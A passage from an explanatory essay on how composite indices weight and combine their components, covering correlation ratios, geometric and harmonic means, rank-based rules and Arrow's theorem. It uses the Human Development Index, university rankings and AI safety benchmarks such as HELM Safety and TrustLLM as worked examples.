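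If the curve is a straight line, the correlation ratio is the squared correlation, as in the example of the university dean. If the curve bends, the ratio can be much higher. Suppose three entities score 0, 50 and 100 on a component and 80, 40 and 80 on the index. The correlation is zero, but we can work out the index score exactly from the component score, so the ratio is 1.

The correlation ratio is never negative, but the ratios need not add up to one, because each component's ratio includes what it shares with the others. In the dean's second example, the ratios of 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for each of the other two add up to about 1.5, while the covariance shares are 23, 39 and 39 per cent. Publications rank last on both measures, but the gap is much wider on the correlation ratio.

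The difference is larger for HELM Safety, where SimpleSafetyTests has a squared correlation of 0.67 with the index but a covariance share of only 8.7 per cent. This is mainly because Grok 4 has the lowest score on both SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench, so the easier SimpleSafetyTests correlates strongly with the index even though Grok 4's gap comes mostly from HarmBench. The squared correlation is therefore better for checking whether a component agrees with the index, and the covariance share is better for finding where the differences in index scores come from. HarmBench is high on both. By the European Commission guide's rule of thumb, HarmBench is dominant, with a correlation of 0.995, and XSTest is under-represented, with a correlation of 0.10.

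Fitting a curve takes plenty of data, because with six models a flexible enough curve can pass through every point and give each component a ratio of 1. The covariance share and the squared correlation are safer for a short table, though they are also rough.

### What Paruolo and colleagues found

Paruolo and colleagues estimated correlation ratios for six published indices and compared them with the stated weights. They fitted a separate line around each point to allow for curved relationships. For the 2009 Human Development Index, they used the 142 of 182 countries that had complete data. They also studied two university rankings from 2008, the Shanghai ranking (503 universities) and the one linked to the *Times Higher Education Supplement* (400).

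The last column below rescales the ratios to add up to 100 per cent within each index. Its figures for the *Times Higher* ranking come from *Weights and importance in linear aggregation*, a shorter paper by Saltelli, Saisana and Paruolo.

| Index | Component | Stated weight | Correlation ratio | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2009 | Life expectancy | 33% | 0.80 | 25% |
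| | Adult literacy | 22% | 0.78 | 24% |
| | Enrolment in education | 11% | 0.81 | 25% |
| | Income per head | 33% | 0.84 | 26% |
| *Times Higher* ranking, 2008 | Academics' opinions | 40% | 0.81 | 36% |
| | Employers' opinions | 10% | 0.54 | 24% |
| | Staff per student | 20% | 0.21 | 9% |
| | Citations per staff member | 20% | 0.38 | 17% |
| | International staff | 5% | 0.12 | 5% |
| | International students | 5% | 0.16 | 7% |

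In the Human Development Index, enrolment has a third of life expectancy's stated weight but the same influence by this measure. Correlations between the four components range from 0.70 to 0.81, so each puts the countries in much the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". In the *Times Higher* ranking, employers' opinions have more than twice their intended influence, while staff per student, the main measure of teaching, has less than half. The Shanghai ranking gives its components weights of 10 or 20 per cent, but their rescaled influence is between 15 and 19 per cent.

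To compare whole indices, Paruolo and colleagues take the component with the largest stated weight as a reference. They divide every other component's weight and correlation ratio by those of the reference, and report the largest difference between a component's two results. For enrolment, with income as the reference, the results are 0.33 and 0.96, a difference of 0.63. The largest difference is 0.36 for the Shanghai ranking and 0.42 for the *Times Higher* one.

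Equal stated weights sometimes give components similar influence. The 2010 Human Development Index has three equally weighted components with ratios of 0.84, 0.87 and 0.90, and its largest difference is 0.07. The Index of African Governance also has equal weights, but its rule of law component has a ratio of 0.76, compared with 0.50 to 0.63 for the other four. The Sustainable Society Index had the largest difference of the six indices, 0.91. Two of its components have the same stated weight but ratios of 0.64 and 0.06, because some of its components correlate negatively.

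These ratios describe the current differences between countries. The stated weights still determine how much a country gains by improving, so a point on life expectancy adds three times as much as a point on enrolment.

### Why changing the weights may not help

Index makers who find a mismatch between a component's intended and actual influence may look for weights that correct it. Paruolo and colleagues found that this often can't be done without making some weights negative.

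Non-negative weights cannot always give components the influence that an index's makers want. Suppose that x₁ and x₂ have the same spread and correlate at 0.8, and that the makers want x₁ to have twice the influence of x₂, as measured by squared correlation with the index. If x₂ gets no weight, the index is x₁, which has a squared correlation of 1 with itself and 0.64 with x₂. Any positive weight on x₂ lowers the ratio between the two, so with non-negative weights x₁ can have at most 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times the influence of x₂. To reach 2, the weights would have to be about 1.27 and −0.27, and entities would lose points for doing well on x₂.

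For any number of components, if the relations are straight lines, the required weights are proportional to

Σ⁻¹g

where Σ is the table of variances and covariances of the components, and gᵢ is component i's standard deviation multiplied by its target correlation with the index. Paruolo and colleagues prove that there is only one solution. If it includes a negative weight, no set of non-negative weights will do. They solved the problem for five of the six indices, leaving out the well-balanced 2010 Human Development Index, and only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution without negative weights.

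Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, extended the search to curved relations. Their program tries different weights, estimates the correlation ratios for each set and rescales them to add up to one. It looks for the set that brings them closest to the targets, which are the makers' stated weights. The results for three indices, with weights of zero or more, were these:

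| Index | Entities | Stated weights | Influence before | Influence after | Weights required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource Governance Index | 58 countries | 40% on reporting practices, 20% on each of three others | Reporting 30%, others 21–28% | Reporting 37%, others 19–26% | Almost 100% on reporting |
| Good Country Index | 125 countries | Seven equal | 2–24% | 6–16% | Zero or nearly zero on three components |
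| Water Retention Index | 4,789 drainage basins | Five equal | 10–31% | 20% each | 10–29% |

The search for new weights worked for the Water Retention Index because its components are only weakly correlated. The Good Country Index averages seven rankings of the same countries, so its components all have about the same spread, and their unequal influence comes from the correlations between them. The component for international peace and security correlates negatively with the other six. The new weights would move Sudan up 86 places and South Africa down 67.

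Becker and colleagues also split each correlation ratio into two parts. They predict component i from the other components and keep the prediction errors, which represent what is unique to component i. The share of the index's variance that these errors explain is the uncorrelated part of the ratio, and the rest comes from correlation with the other components. If nearly all of a component's influence comes from correlation, changing its weight will change that influence little.

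Becker and colleagues suggest that the Resource Governance Index could drop three of its four components, since the reporting practices component already captures much of the information in the others. That would be a poor choice for an index meant to encourage reform. A country that improved its mining laws would gain nothing unless its reporting improved too, although the legal component would still look influential. Becker and colleagues do warn against applying the optimised weights blindly, and recommend using them to learn how an index behaves.

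The covariance share does not have the same limit. As long as no component is an exact weighted sum of the others, every set of positive target shares tᵢ that adds up to one has a set of positive weights that produces it. These are the weights that minimise ½Var(Y) − Σ tᵢ ln wᵢ, rescaled to add up to one. But they may be absurd. To bring HarmBench's share down to 20 per cent in the November table, with the other four tests weighted equally, its stated weight would have to be about 1.6 per cent. One point on SimpleSafetyTests would then be worth nearly 16 points on HarmBench. The six models would still rank in the same order, though the gap between first and last would shrink from 0.14 to 0.04.

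### Should influence follow differences?

A defender of HELM Safety could argue that HarmBench should have the most influence because it is where the models differ. A test of plainly harmful requests can't rank the models if they all refuse every request. *The Use of Information Entropy and Expert Opinion* treats separating the entities as a goal, and proposes weights that separate them as much as possible within limits based on experts' views.

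The reply is right if a point is worth the same on every component and the scores are accurate. In the earlier vaccine example, if all the vaccines did equally well against one strain, the other strains should decide the ranking, because they would account for all the difference in how many people fall ill.

A point on one HELM Safety test has no fixed relation to a point on another. The spread of scores depends partly on how hard the test is. Kaiyom and colleagues describe HarmBench as the most difficult of the five tests and SimpleSafetyTests as a rough lower bound. They also tried a harder version of HarmBench on nine models, adding machine-generated text designed to defeat the models' safeguards. The three models that did best on the ordinary version scored between 0.90 and 0.98 on it and between 0.60 and 0.88 on the harder one, so the gap between the highest and lowest of their scores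 more than tripled. Using the harder version would have given HarmBench more influence on the ranking of these three models, even with the same stated weight.

A small difference on an easy test may also matter more than a large one on a hard test. Grok 4's 0.92 on SimpleSafetyTests means it failed on about eight in 100 plainly harmful requests. With equal weights, those failures lower its composite score only as much as an eight-point drop on HarmBench would. Someone who thinks failures on plainly harmful requests are much worse has a good argument for giving SimpleSafetyTests more weight. The test's low covariance share doesn't strengthen that argument, which depends on how bad the failures are.

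The reply also assumes that the aim is to rank entities. Some exams judge each candidate against a fixed standard, and *A more generally useful measure of the weight of examination components* questions whether measures based on variance or rank order suit them. The same doubt applies to an index used to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A test that every current model passes doesn't affect the ranking, but it is still needed in case the next model fails it.

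### The shares depend on who is in the table

As models improve, tests stop separating them. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), most models released in 2024 and 2025 average between 0.90 and 0.98 on HELM Safety, and the tests may be too coarse to tell the leading ones apart. Stanford AIMS's *HarmBench* page now lists the test as saturated, meaning it has little room left to separate strong models.

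The scores of 31 May 2026, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), give very different covariance shares from those of November, although the five tests and their stated weights are the same. The first May column leaves out Gemini 3.1 Pro because of its doubtful zero on BBQ:

| Component | November 2025, six models | May 2026, seven models | The seven without Mistral | The seven plus Gemini, counting its zero |
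|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 82% | 33% | 28% | 23% |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 9% | 8% | 12% | 6% |
| BBQ | 5% | 48% | 31% | 58% |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 4% | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| XSTest | 0.5% | 8% | 30% | 10% |

BBQ's share rose from 5 per cent to 48, mainly because Mistral scored 0.14 on it, DeepSeek 0.49 and Grok 0.63. If some of these scores are errors, they are now among the main causes of the differences in the index. Counting Gemini's zero would raise BBQ's share to 58 per cent. A sudden rise in a component's share is therefore a good reason to check its data before looking for an explanation in the models.

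Removing Mistral alone raises XSTest's covariance share from 8 to 30 per cent. Mistral's total is so far below the others that the six pairs that include it, out of 21, carry 64 per cent of the weight in the average over pairs. XSTest explains little of those large gaps because Mistral scores about as well on it as most of the others do. Without Mistral, Z.ai's 0.46 on XSTest accounts for much more of the remaining differences in total score. Anyone who publishes covariance shares should say which entities they cover, and someone choosing between a few leading models should recalculate the shares for those models alone.

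## Deciding how far a strength may offset a weakness

Choosing how to combine an index's components is separate from choosing their weights. In a weighted mean, a strength can offset any weakness at a constant rate. Other rules require more strength to offset each point lost as the weakness gets worse, or allow no offsetting at all. Most of these rules rank B ahead of A.

### The price of a point

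Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, derive the price for any formula. Suppose that an entity loses one point on component j. The substitution rate S is the number of points it must gain on component r to keep the same index score I. To a first approximation, it is the ratio of the two slopes:

S = (∂I/∂xⱼ) / (∂I/∂xᵣ)

In a weighted mean the slopes are the weights, so S is the constant ratio wⱼ/wᵣ. With equal weights, a one-point gain on component 2 offsets a one-point loss on component 1, even if A has only 5 points left there instead of 40. In a sustainability index built this way, enough economic growth makes up for any amount of environmental destruction, and clean air makes up for a lack of drinking water.

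Like Paruolo and colleagues, Munda and Nardo object to choosing weights to express importance and then using them to set how much of a gain in one component offsets a loss in another. Index makers who want weights to mean importance need a rule that doesn't let high scores offset low ones, such as one that treats each component as a vote. Intermediate rules allow offsetting but require larger gains to make up for a given loss as the scores become more uneven.

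### Means that penalise a weak score

The power means are a family of averages with one adjustable number, p:

Mₚ = (w₁x₁ᵖ + w₂x₂ᵖ + … + wₖxₖᵖ)^(1/p)

At p = 1 this is the ordinary weighted mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which with equal weights is the k-th root of the product of the k scores. At p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, and as p falls without limit it approaches the lowest score. The table applies these to A (95, 40, 45), B (60, 58, 59) and the earlier entity C (100, 57, 58):

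| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 60.0 | 59.0 | 71.7 |
| p = 0.5 | 57.7 | 59.0 | 70.4 |
| Geometric mean (p → 0) | 55.5 | 59.0 | 69.1 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 51.9 | 59.0 | 67.0 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 40 | 58 | 57 |

B's scores are so even that its average hardly changes, while A's falls at every step. A ranks above B only when p is above about 0.79, so even a slight penalty for unevenness reverses their order. C ranks first at every step except the minimum, where it is one point behind B.

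For a power mean, the substitution rate is (wⱼ/wᵣ)(xᵣ/xⱼ)^(1−p), which rises as xⱼ falls. In an equally weighted geometric mean, A would need about 2.4 (95/40) more points on component 1 to make up for one point lost on component 2. In an equally weighted harmonic mean, it would need about 5.6. If the index is the minimum score, no gain on component 1 would be enough.

The geometric mean also keeps the ranking the same when all the scores on one component are multiplied by the same number, because every entity's index changes by the same factor. Index makers who use it therefore don't need to worry about the width of a component's range, which acts as a hidden weight in an arithmetic mean.

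Index makers who use a geometric mean need to consider where each component's scale starts, because the starting point can change the ranking. Suppose one entity scores 20 and 90 on two components and another scores 40 and 50. The second leads by 44.7 to 42.4 on the geometric mean. If the makers lower the bottom of the first component's scale by 20 points, the scores on that component rise to 40 and 60, and the first entity leads by 60 to 54.8. With an arithmetic mean, the change would have added the same amount to both entities' averages and left their order the same.

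A single zero makes the geometric mean zero, so an entity with scores of 100, 100 and 0 ties with one that has three zeros. Small differences near zero can also change the index a lot. Gemini 3.1 Pro's doubtful 0.00 on BBQ could mean anything from no right answers to four, out of 999. The geometric mean of its five HELM Safety scores would be 0 with no right answers, 0.22 with one and 0.30 with four, yet the published table would show the same BBQ score in each case. Some index makers avoid this by raising zeros to a small positive number, but the result then depends heavily on which number they pick.

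On an index where lower is safer, such as the Risk Index, uneven scores lower the geometric mean and so make the overall result look safer. Subtracting A's and B's scores from 100 gives risk scores of 5, 60 and 55 for A, and 40, 42 and 41 for B. Their geometric means are 25.5 and 41.0, so A looks far safer because of its one excellent score. The index's makers have to reverse such scores before taking the geometric mean.

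The minimum depends only on the worst score. An entity can improve on every other component without changing its index, and two entities with the same lowest score tie however much their other scores differ. Taking the minimum also counts equal scores on different components as equally bad. In the HELM Safety scores of November 2025, five of the six models score lowest on HarmBench, the hardest of the five tests. Ranking the models by their minimum gives the same order as ranking them by HarmBench alone, although a failure on SimpleSafetyTests, whose requests are plainly harmful, may be worse than one on HarmBench.

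### A penalty for unevenness, and thresholds

The Mazziotta-Pareto index, named after two Italian statisticians, keeps the arithmetic mean and subtracts a penalty:

MPI = M − S²/M

Here M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the entity's component scores. On the scores as they stand, A's penalty is 616.7/60, or 10.3 points, and B's is 0.01, so B leads by 59.0 to 49.7. For fairly even scores, a power mean with exponent p is roughly M − (1 − p)S²/2M, so the penalty is close to that of a harmonic mean and about twice that of a geometric one. The advantage is that readers can see the average and the deduction separately. A zero on one component also lowers the entity's score by only a limited amount.

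However, raising a score can lower the index. If A raised its score on component 1 from 95 to 100, its mean would rise by 1.67 but its penalty would rise by 1.70, so its index would fall slightly. Mazziotta and Pareto's standard version makes this very unlikely because it first rescales each component to a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A score would have to be many standard deviations above average before raising it lowered the index. The penalty is also much milder on that scale. An entity with scores of 130, 100 and 100 has a mean of 110 and loses only 1.8 points, although its whole lead comes from one exceptional score.

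The makers of an index can also set a minimum threshold for a component, and exclude an entity that falls below it, cap its grade or mark it as failing. They can still use a plain average for entities above the threshold. With a threshold of 50 on every component, A fails despite its 95, and B passes. A threshold suits qualities where a certain level is enough and more is welcome but not necessary.

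The drawback of a threshold is that a tiny difference in score can decide whether a model passes, which matters more when the measurement is rough. Suppose a model must refuse at least 95 of the 100 requests in SimpleSafetyTests, and that these requests are like a random sample of all plainly harmful ones. A model that refuses 97 per cent of such requests in the long run would fail about 8 per cent of the time, and one that refuses 92 per cent would pass about 18 per cent of the time. Makers of an index can use more questions, or report a borderline result as undecided. They should also set the threshold before they see the scores, since moving it by a point afterwards is an easy way to remove an unwelcome winner.

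### The Human Development Index changes its mean

The best-known change of mean came in 2010, when the United Nations Development Programme began to combine health, education and income with a geometric mean. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, calls this arguably the most significant measurement innovation in that year's report. The programme also replaced several of the underlying measures and moved the end points of the scales, so comparing the 2009 and 2010 tables doesn't isolate the effect of the new mean.

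UNDP (2010) explained that poor performance in any dimension would now show directly in the index, and that the new formula captured how well rounded a country's performance was. Klugman and Kovacevic (2011), in *Measuring Wellbeing*, give a fuller case, drawing on a longer defence by Klugman, Rodríguez and Choi. Under the old average, the priority given to health did not depend on how healthy a country was. They argue that people need a basic level of each capability to make use of the others, since schooling is of little use to someone who is starving. They also favour the geometric mean because it is not affected by the width of each scale. They accept that the bottom of each scale now matters, because a country at the minimum on one component would score zero overall. They therefore treat the minimums as subsistence levels, below which a society could hardly survive. For 2010 these were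 a life expectancy of 20 years and an income of $163 per head.

The economist Martin Ravallion, then at the World Bank, objected to the prices that the formula implied. Any index that combines income with life expectancy puts a value in money on an extra year of life. With a geometric mean, the bounds of 2010 and income on a logarithmic scale, which the old index also used, the value is

Y × ln(Y/163) / (L − 20)

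where Y is income per head and L is life expectancy. Zimbabwe, the poorest country, had an income of about $176 and a life expectancy of about 47, which gives roughly half a dollar. Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, puts it at $0.51. A policy that raised income by 52 cents per person and shortened life expectancy by a year would therefore have counted as progress in human development. In the richest countries a year was worth about $9,000. The ratio between the richest and the poorest country was over 17,000 to 1, while the ratio of their incomes was 460 to 1.

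The geometric mean was mainly responsible for the low value placed on an extra year of life in Zimbabwe. With the same bounds, an arithmetic mean values a year at about a tenth of income in every country, or $18 in Zimbabwe. A geometric mean rewards gains in the weakest component most. In Zimbabwe that was income, which was so close to the $163 minimum that it scored only 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small gain in income therefore counted as much as an extra year of life.

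Francisco Rodríguez, head of research at the office that produces the index, replied that the index does not put a price on life, because it measures capabilities (people's opportunities to live in ways they have reason to value) and not welfare. In *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, he argues that extra income adds almost nothing to capabilities in a rich country and a great deal in a poor one, so the exchange rate between health and income should differ enormously between the two. In his view, the critics had offered no moral principle to replace imperfect substitution.

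Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, replies that a defender of the new formula cannot dismiss trade-offs as irrelevant, because the objection to the old formula, that it allowed perfect substitution, was itself about trade-offs. This seems right. Even as a measure of capabilities, the index still rises when Zimbabwe exchanges a year of life for 52 cents. Rodríguez's argument explains why the exchange rate should vary with income, but not why it should be so low in Zimbabwe. That rate depends largely on the formula's minimum income of $163. With a minimum of $100, the same formula would value a year of life there at about $3.70, seven times as much.

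Rather than return to the old average, Ravallion proposed an alternative from the economist Satya Chakravarty, which averages the component scores after raising each to a power between 0 and 1. It ranks countries in the same order as a power mean with p set to that power, so it lies between the arithmetic and geometric means, and a single component cannot reduce it to zero. The journal version, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2012), adds that the index's new formula values extra schooling at many times its economic return. A later paper, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, finds that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but the Human Development Index has more sensible rankings. Someone building an index may therefore miss a fault if they check only the rankings or only the trade-offs.

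The change lowered scores in poor countries, though a lower score need not mean a lower rank. Sub-Saharan Africa's average was 62.3 per cent of the world's under the new formula, and Rodríguez reports that it would have been 64.1 per cent under the old one. The order can change where two countries have similar averages but one is much less even. The bottom three countries of 2010 include such a case, as a recalculation from UNDP's country data shows:

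| Country | Health | Education | Income | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Niger | 0.514 | 0.157 | 0.219 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 0.443 | 0.347 | 0.089 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Zimbabwe | 0.427 | 0.519 | 0.012 | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Zimbabwe came last of 169 countries, but a plain average of the same three scores would have put it ahead of the other two countries. With a minimum income of $100, its geometric mean would have been 0.26 instead of 0.14, which would still have been the lowest of the three countries, but only narrowly.

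### Rules that use only the order

Instead of changing the mean, makers can discard the sizes of the gaps and treat each component as a voter that puts the entities in order. Three rules of this kind are common:

- Average rank, or the Borda rule, takes an entity's place on each component and averages the places. The lowest average wins.
- Pairwise majority compares two entities at a time. The one that does better on more components wins. An entity that beats every rival in this way is a Condorcet winner, after the French mathematician who studied the method in the eighteenth century.
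- The Kemeny rule considers every possible ranking and picks the one that contradicts the fewest pairwise results on the separate components.

The order is C, A, B on component 1 and B, C, A on components 2 and 3. B beats both A and C on two of the three components, and C beats A on all three. Pairwise majority and the Kemeny rule therefore rank them B, C, A, but the arithmetic mean ranks them C, A, B.

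Munda and Nardo prefer rules that always elect a Condorcet winner if there is one, because the weights can then act as votes and so express importance. If component 1 had 40 per cent of the votes and the others had 30 per cent each, B would still beat A by 60 to 40. A would win only if component 1 had more than half of the votes, whereas 31.4 per cent of the weight is enough in the weighted mean.

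Counting wins ignores how large the differences are, a drawback that Munda and Nardo acknowledge. B beats C because it is one point ahead on two components, although it is 40 points behind on the third. If scores can be off by a point or two, B's two wins may be luck. An index's makers can reduce this problem by counting a win only when the margin exceeds the likely error. With a minimum margin of two points, C would beat B by one component to none.

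### When a newcomer changes the order of two others

With only B and C in the table, B's average rank is 1.33 and C's is 1.67, so B leads. When A joins, it ranks between them on component 1. B falls to third on that component, and B and C now both average 1.67. If another entity like A joins, with scores of 90, 30 and 30, B drops to fourth on component 1 and its average becomes 2.00, so C leads. B's and C's own scores have not changed, and neither newcomer was a serious contender. A company that expected its model to be in C's position could gain by entering a few weaker versions of it.

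Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, give a more intricate example. Nine tasks rank three models as follows:

| Number of tasks | Order of the models |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2 |

Counting wins over all tasks and opponents, which amounts to ranking by average place, Models 1 and 2 tie on 10 and Model 3 has 7. Now add Model 4, which loses to Model 2 on every task but beats Model 1 on three of them. Model 2 has 19 wins and Model 1 only 16, so the tie is broken. (The paper prints 17 for Model 1, but this does not affect the order.)

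The first three models also show the weakness of pairwise majority. Model 1 beats Model 2 on six tasks out of nine, Model 2 beats Model 3 on seven, and Model 3 beats Model 1 on five. These results form a cycle, so they do not yield a ranking. The Kemeny rule still produces one by choosing the order that contradicts the fewest pairwise results. Here that order is 1, 2, 3, which contradicts 3 + 2 + 5 = 10 of the 27. Model 1 stays ahead of Model 2 when Model 4 joins. But if Model 2 drops out instead, Model 3 moves from last place to first, because it beats Model 1 in the only remaining contest.

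No cleverer rule of this kind can avoid all these problems. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with at least three entities and two voters, no rule based only on orders can meet all of these conditions:

- It produces a complete and consistent ranking, whatever the voters' orders are.
- If every voter puts one entity above another, so does the final ranking.
- No single voter always decides the result.
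- The final order of two entities depends only on how the voters order those two.

Average rank violates the last condition. Pairwise majority satisfies it but sometimes fails to produce a ranking. The theorem does not apply to an arithmetic mean on fixed scales, because the mean uses the sizes of the scores, and adding a new entry cannot change the order of two others. If the end points of the scales come from the table, a new entry can change that order, as S did with P and Q. Index makers who use the mean also have to accept that strengths will offset weaknesses, and justify putting the scores on a common scale.

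### How often this happens with AI tests

The first large comparisons of rank rules with averages on AI tests favoured ranks. Colombo, Noiry and colleagues (2022), in *What are the best systems?*, recommended the Kemeny rule but used average rank as an approximation, because finding the exact Kemeny order is impractical with many systems. (Eight entities have only 40,320 possible orders, which a computer can check in moments.) On three language benchmarks, GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME, average rank and average score picked the same winner each time, and their complete rankings had Kendall correlations from 0.82 to 0.92. However, the third-best system on XTREME by average score was sixth by average rank. When Colombo and colleagues left out tasks at random, rank-based orderings stayed closer to the ranking from all tasks than averages did.

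They also simulated 20 systems on 20 tasks and reversed the true order on some of the tasks. Ranking by average score became badly wrong after two to five reversals, while a two-stage rule that first ranks systems on each question withstood about ten. But the reversed tasks generally had a wider spread of scores than the sound ones, which particularly distorts an average of unrescaled scores. The experiment is therefore good evidence for using ranks where the scales differ or some of the data may be bad, but weaker evidence against averaging scores that are already comparable.

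Zhang and Hardt's results are less favourable to ranks. For 11 benchmarks that rank by wins, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose addition would most disturb the order at the top. On more than half of the benchmarks, at least one model moved by half the length of the list or more. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of each task's correct answers with random ones. This pulls every model's score towards chance without changing the order on that task, but it narrows the spread of the task's scores and so reduces its influence on the average.

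The benchmarks whose task rankings disagreed most were also the least stable. The correlation between disagreement and instability was 0.96 or 0.77, depending on the measure, for benchmarks that average scores, and 0.61 or 0.50 for those that use ranks. Zhang and Hardt conclude that a benchmark becomes less stable as it becomes more diverse.

These are worst cases, because the search was designed to find the most damaging change. On an early version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, it reversed the order of 54 per cent of all pairs of models, but some tasks were allowed to lose up to 99 per cent of their correct answers, which is like dividing their weight by a hundred. When each task had to keep at least half of its correct answers, the figure fell to 13 per cent. Random changes would reverse fewer pairs, but the results are a fair guide to how far someone could alter a ranking by deliberately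 choosing the entries or the tasks.

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) uses HELM results on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, and treats measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output as voters. In formal logic, GPT-4 is more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gives shorter answers, Qwen1.5 is more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 is faster than GPT-4 and gives shorter answers. Each model therefore beats one of the others and loses to the other. The paper reports such cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects. In 44 subjects, adding one model to a ranking by average place reversed the order of two others. In world history, for instance, adding Llama-2, the least accurate model, moved GPT-3.5 ahead of Claude 3 Opus.

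Finding a circle somewhere in a subject is much easier than meeting one in a given comparison, though. Across nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and measures, pairwise majority gave a proper ranking in 94 per cent of cases, against 67 per cent for random orders. The choice of measures made the difference:

| Three measures used | Cases with a proper majority ranking |
|---|---|
| All of accuracy | 100% |
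| Two of accuracy, one of efficiency | 99.94% |
| One of accuracy, two of efficiency | 80.84% |

Most of the sets had only three to five models, and larger sets were less likely to have the kinds of structure that rule out circles. In one such structure, the models can be arranged along a line, for example from small to large, so that each measure has a single best point and ranks models lower the further they are from it. With an odd number of measures, pairwise majority then always gives a consistent ranking and avoids Arrow's problems. In practice, makers can skip the theory and check the majority results directly. If these form a circle, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for a model that still beats all the others. If there is none, makers can report the smallest group of models whose members each beat every model outside it. Of the 80 datasets in OpenML, a different collection,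 40 gave a full ranking, another 21 gave a clear winner, and 18 of the remaining 19 gave a shortlist.

Rank rules therefore work best when the components largely agree, which is also when a plain average is least controversial. When components conflict, as some safety tests do, ranks limit the effect of one huge margin but make the result depend more on which other entries are being ranked.

### When safety scores may offset one another

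Letting a high score offset a low one is reasonable when the tests measure the same quality, because averaging them cancels some of the error in each. Taking the minimum would tend to select the score that error lowered most.

Offsetting can also be reasonable between different harms if the aim is to estimate total harm. Harms to different people add up, so the right formula is a weighted sum, with weights for how common and how serious each failure is. A geometric mean would misstate the total, just as it would for the vaccines. Someone who objects that good calibration should not make up for helping to build a biological weapon may be objecting to the equal weights. Giving help with weapons a weight a thousand times larger than calibration would meet part of that objection without changing the formula.

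In some cases no weighting works, such as when an attacker can choose the point of attack. Suppose that a model resists nine methods of bypassing its safeguards every time and the tenth never. Its average resistance is 90 per cent, but anyone who tries all ten methods will get through. The right score here is the minimum, which is zero. But the minimum can also overstate resistance. If a model resists each of ten methods 80 per cent of the time, its minimum is 80 per cent, yet an attacker who tries each method once has an 89 per cent chance of getting through, assuming the attempts are independent.

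A strength also shouldn't offset a weakness when two scores are useful only in combination. A model that refuses every request scores 100 for refusing harmful ones and 0 for answering innocent ones. Its arithmetic mean is 50, the same as for a model that gets half of each right, and gaining points on one score while losing as many on the other would leave the mean unchanged. A geometric mean gives the first model zero, which is fair because it never answers anything.

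Thresholds suit severe harms to people who had no say. A very large weight could represent such a harm, but nobody can estimate that weight well, and a small error in it could decide the whole ranking. People can more easily agree that a model should not give usable help with a dangerous pathogen than agree on how many points of truthfulness should offset that help. A regulator may also have no authority to trade one group's safety for another's convenience.

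One index can combine these rules. Its makers might average the tests that measure the same quality, take the lowest score across the methods an attacker could use, and set thresholds for the most serious failures. They could then combine the remaining scores in a weighted mean, with weights that readers can debate.

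## Checking whether one entity's rank rests on one component

Most published indices use a plain average, so readers have to check for themselves whether a high rank depends on a single score. Five checks help, and they require only the component scores and a spreadsheet. Most compare two entities at a time, usually neighbours in the ranking.

TrustLLM, the average of six scores, is a good test case. In the table that the Future of Life Institute retrieved on 14 May 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ranks first with an average of 0.627, and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Max ranks second with 0.603.

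### Splitting the gap

In a weighted mean, the gap between two entities is the sum of their gaps on the components, each multiplied by its weight:

Y₁ − Y₂ = Σ wᵢ(x₁ᵢ − x₂ᵢ)

Each term is one component's part of the lead. For Claude and Qwen, every weight is a sixth:

| Component | Claude | Qwen | Gap | Part of Claude's lead | Claude's lead without this component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 0.52 | 0.50 | +0.02 | +0.003 | +0.024 |
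| Safety | 0.65 | 0.69 | −0.04 | −0.007 | +0.036 |
| Fairness | 0.40 | 0.39 | +0.01 | +0.002 | +0.026 |
| Privacy | 0.62 | 0.59 | +0.03 | +0.005 | +0.022 |
| Ethics | 0.89 | 0.74 | +0.15 | +0.025 | −0.002 |
| Robustness | 0.68 | 0.71 | −0.03 | −0.005 | +0.034 |
| Average | 0.627 | 0.603 | +0.023 | +0.023 | |

The ethics score contributes 0.025 to Claude's overall lead of 0.023 over Qwen, so the other five components together slightly favour Qwen. According to *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025), the ethics score covers whether a model shares people's general moral standards, how it behaves in ethically difficult situations, and how well it understands its own role and human emotions. Checking whether Claude deserves first place therefore requires a close look at the ethics test.

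### Leaving out one component at a time

The leave-one-out test recomputes the ranking without one component, once for each component. For two entities on an equally weighted index, the table of gaps already contains the answer. If the lead is G and the gap on one of the k components is d, the lead without that component is

(kG − d) / (k − 1)

The order reverses when d/k is greater than G, which means that the component's part is larger than the whole lead.

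Running the test on the whole table also shows how the other models' ranks change. Claude stays first of the eight models when any one component except ethics is removed. Without ethics, Qwen leads Claude by 0.576 to 0.574. The only other change is that xAI's Grok passes DeepSeek, which has the second-highest ethics score, for sixth place.

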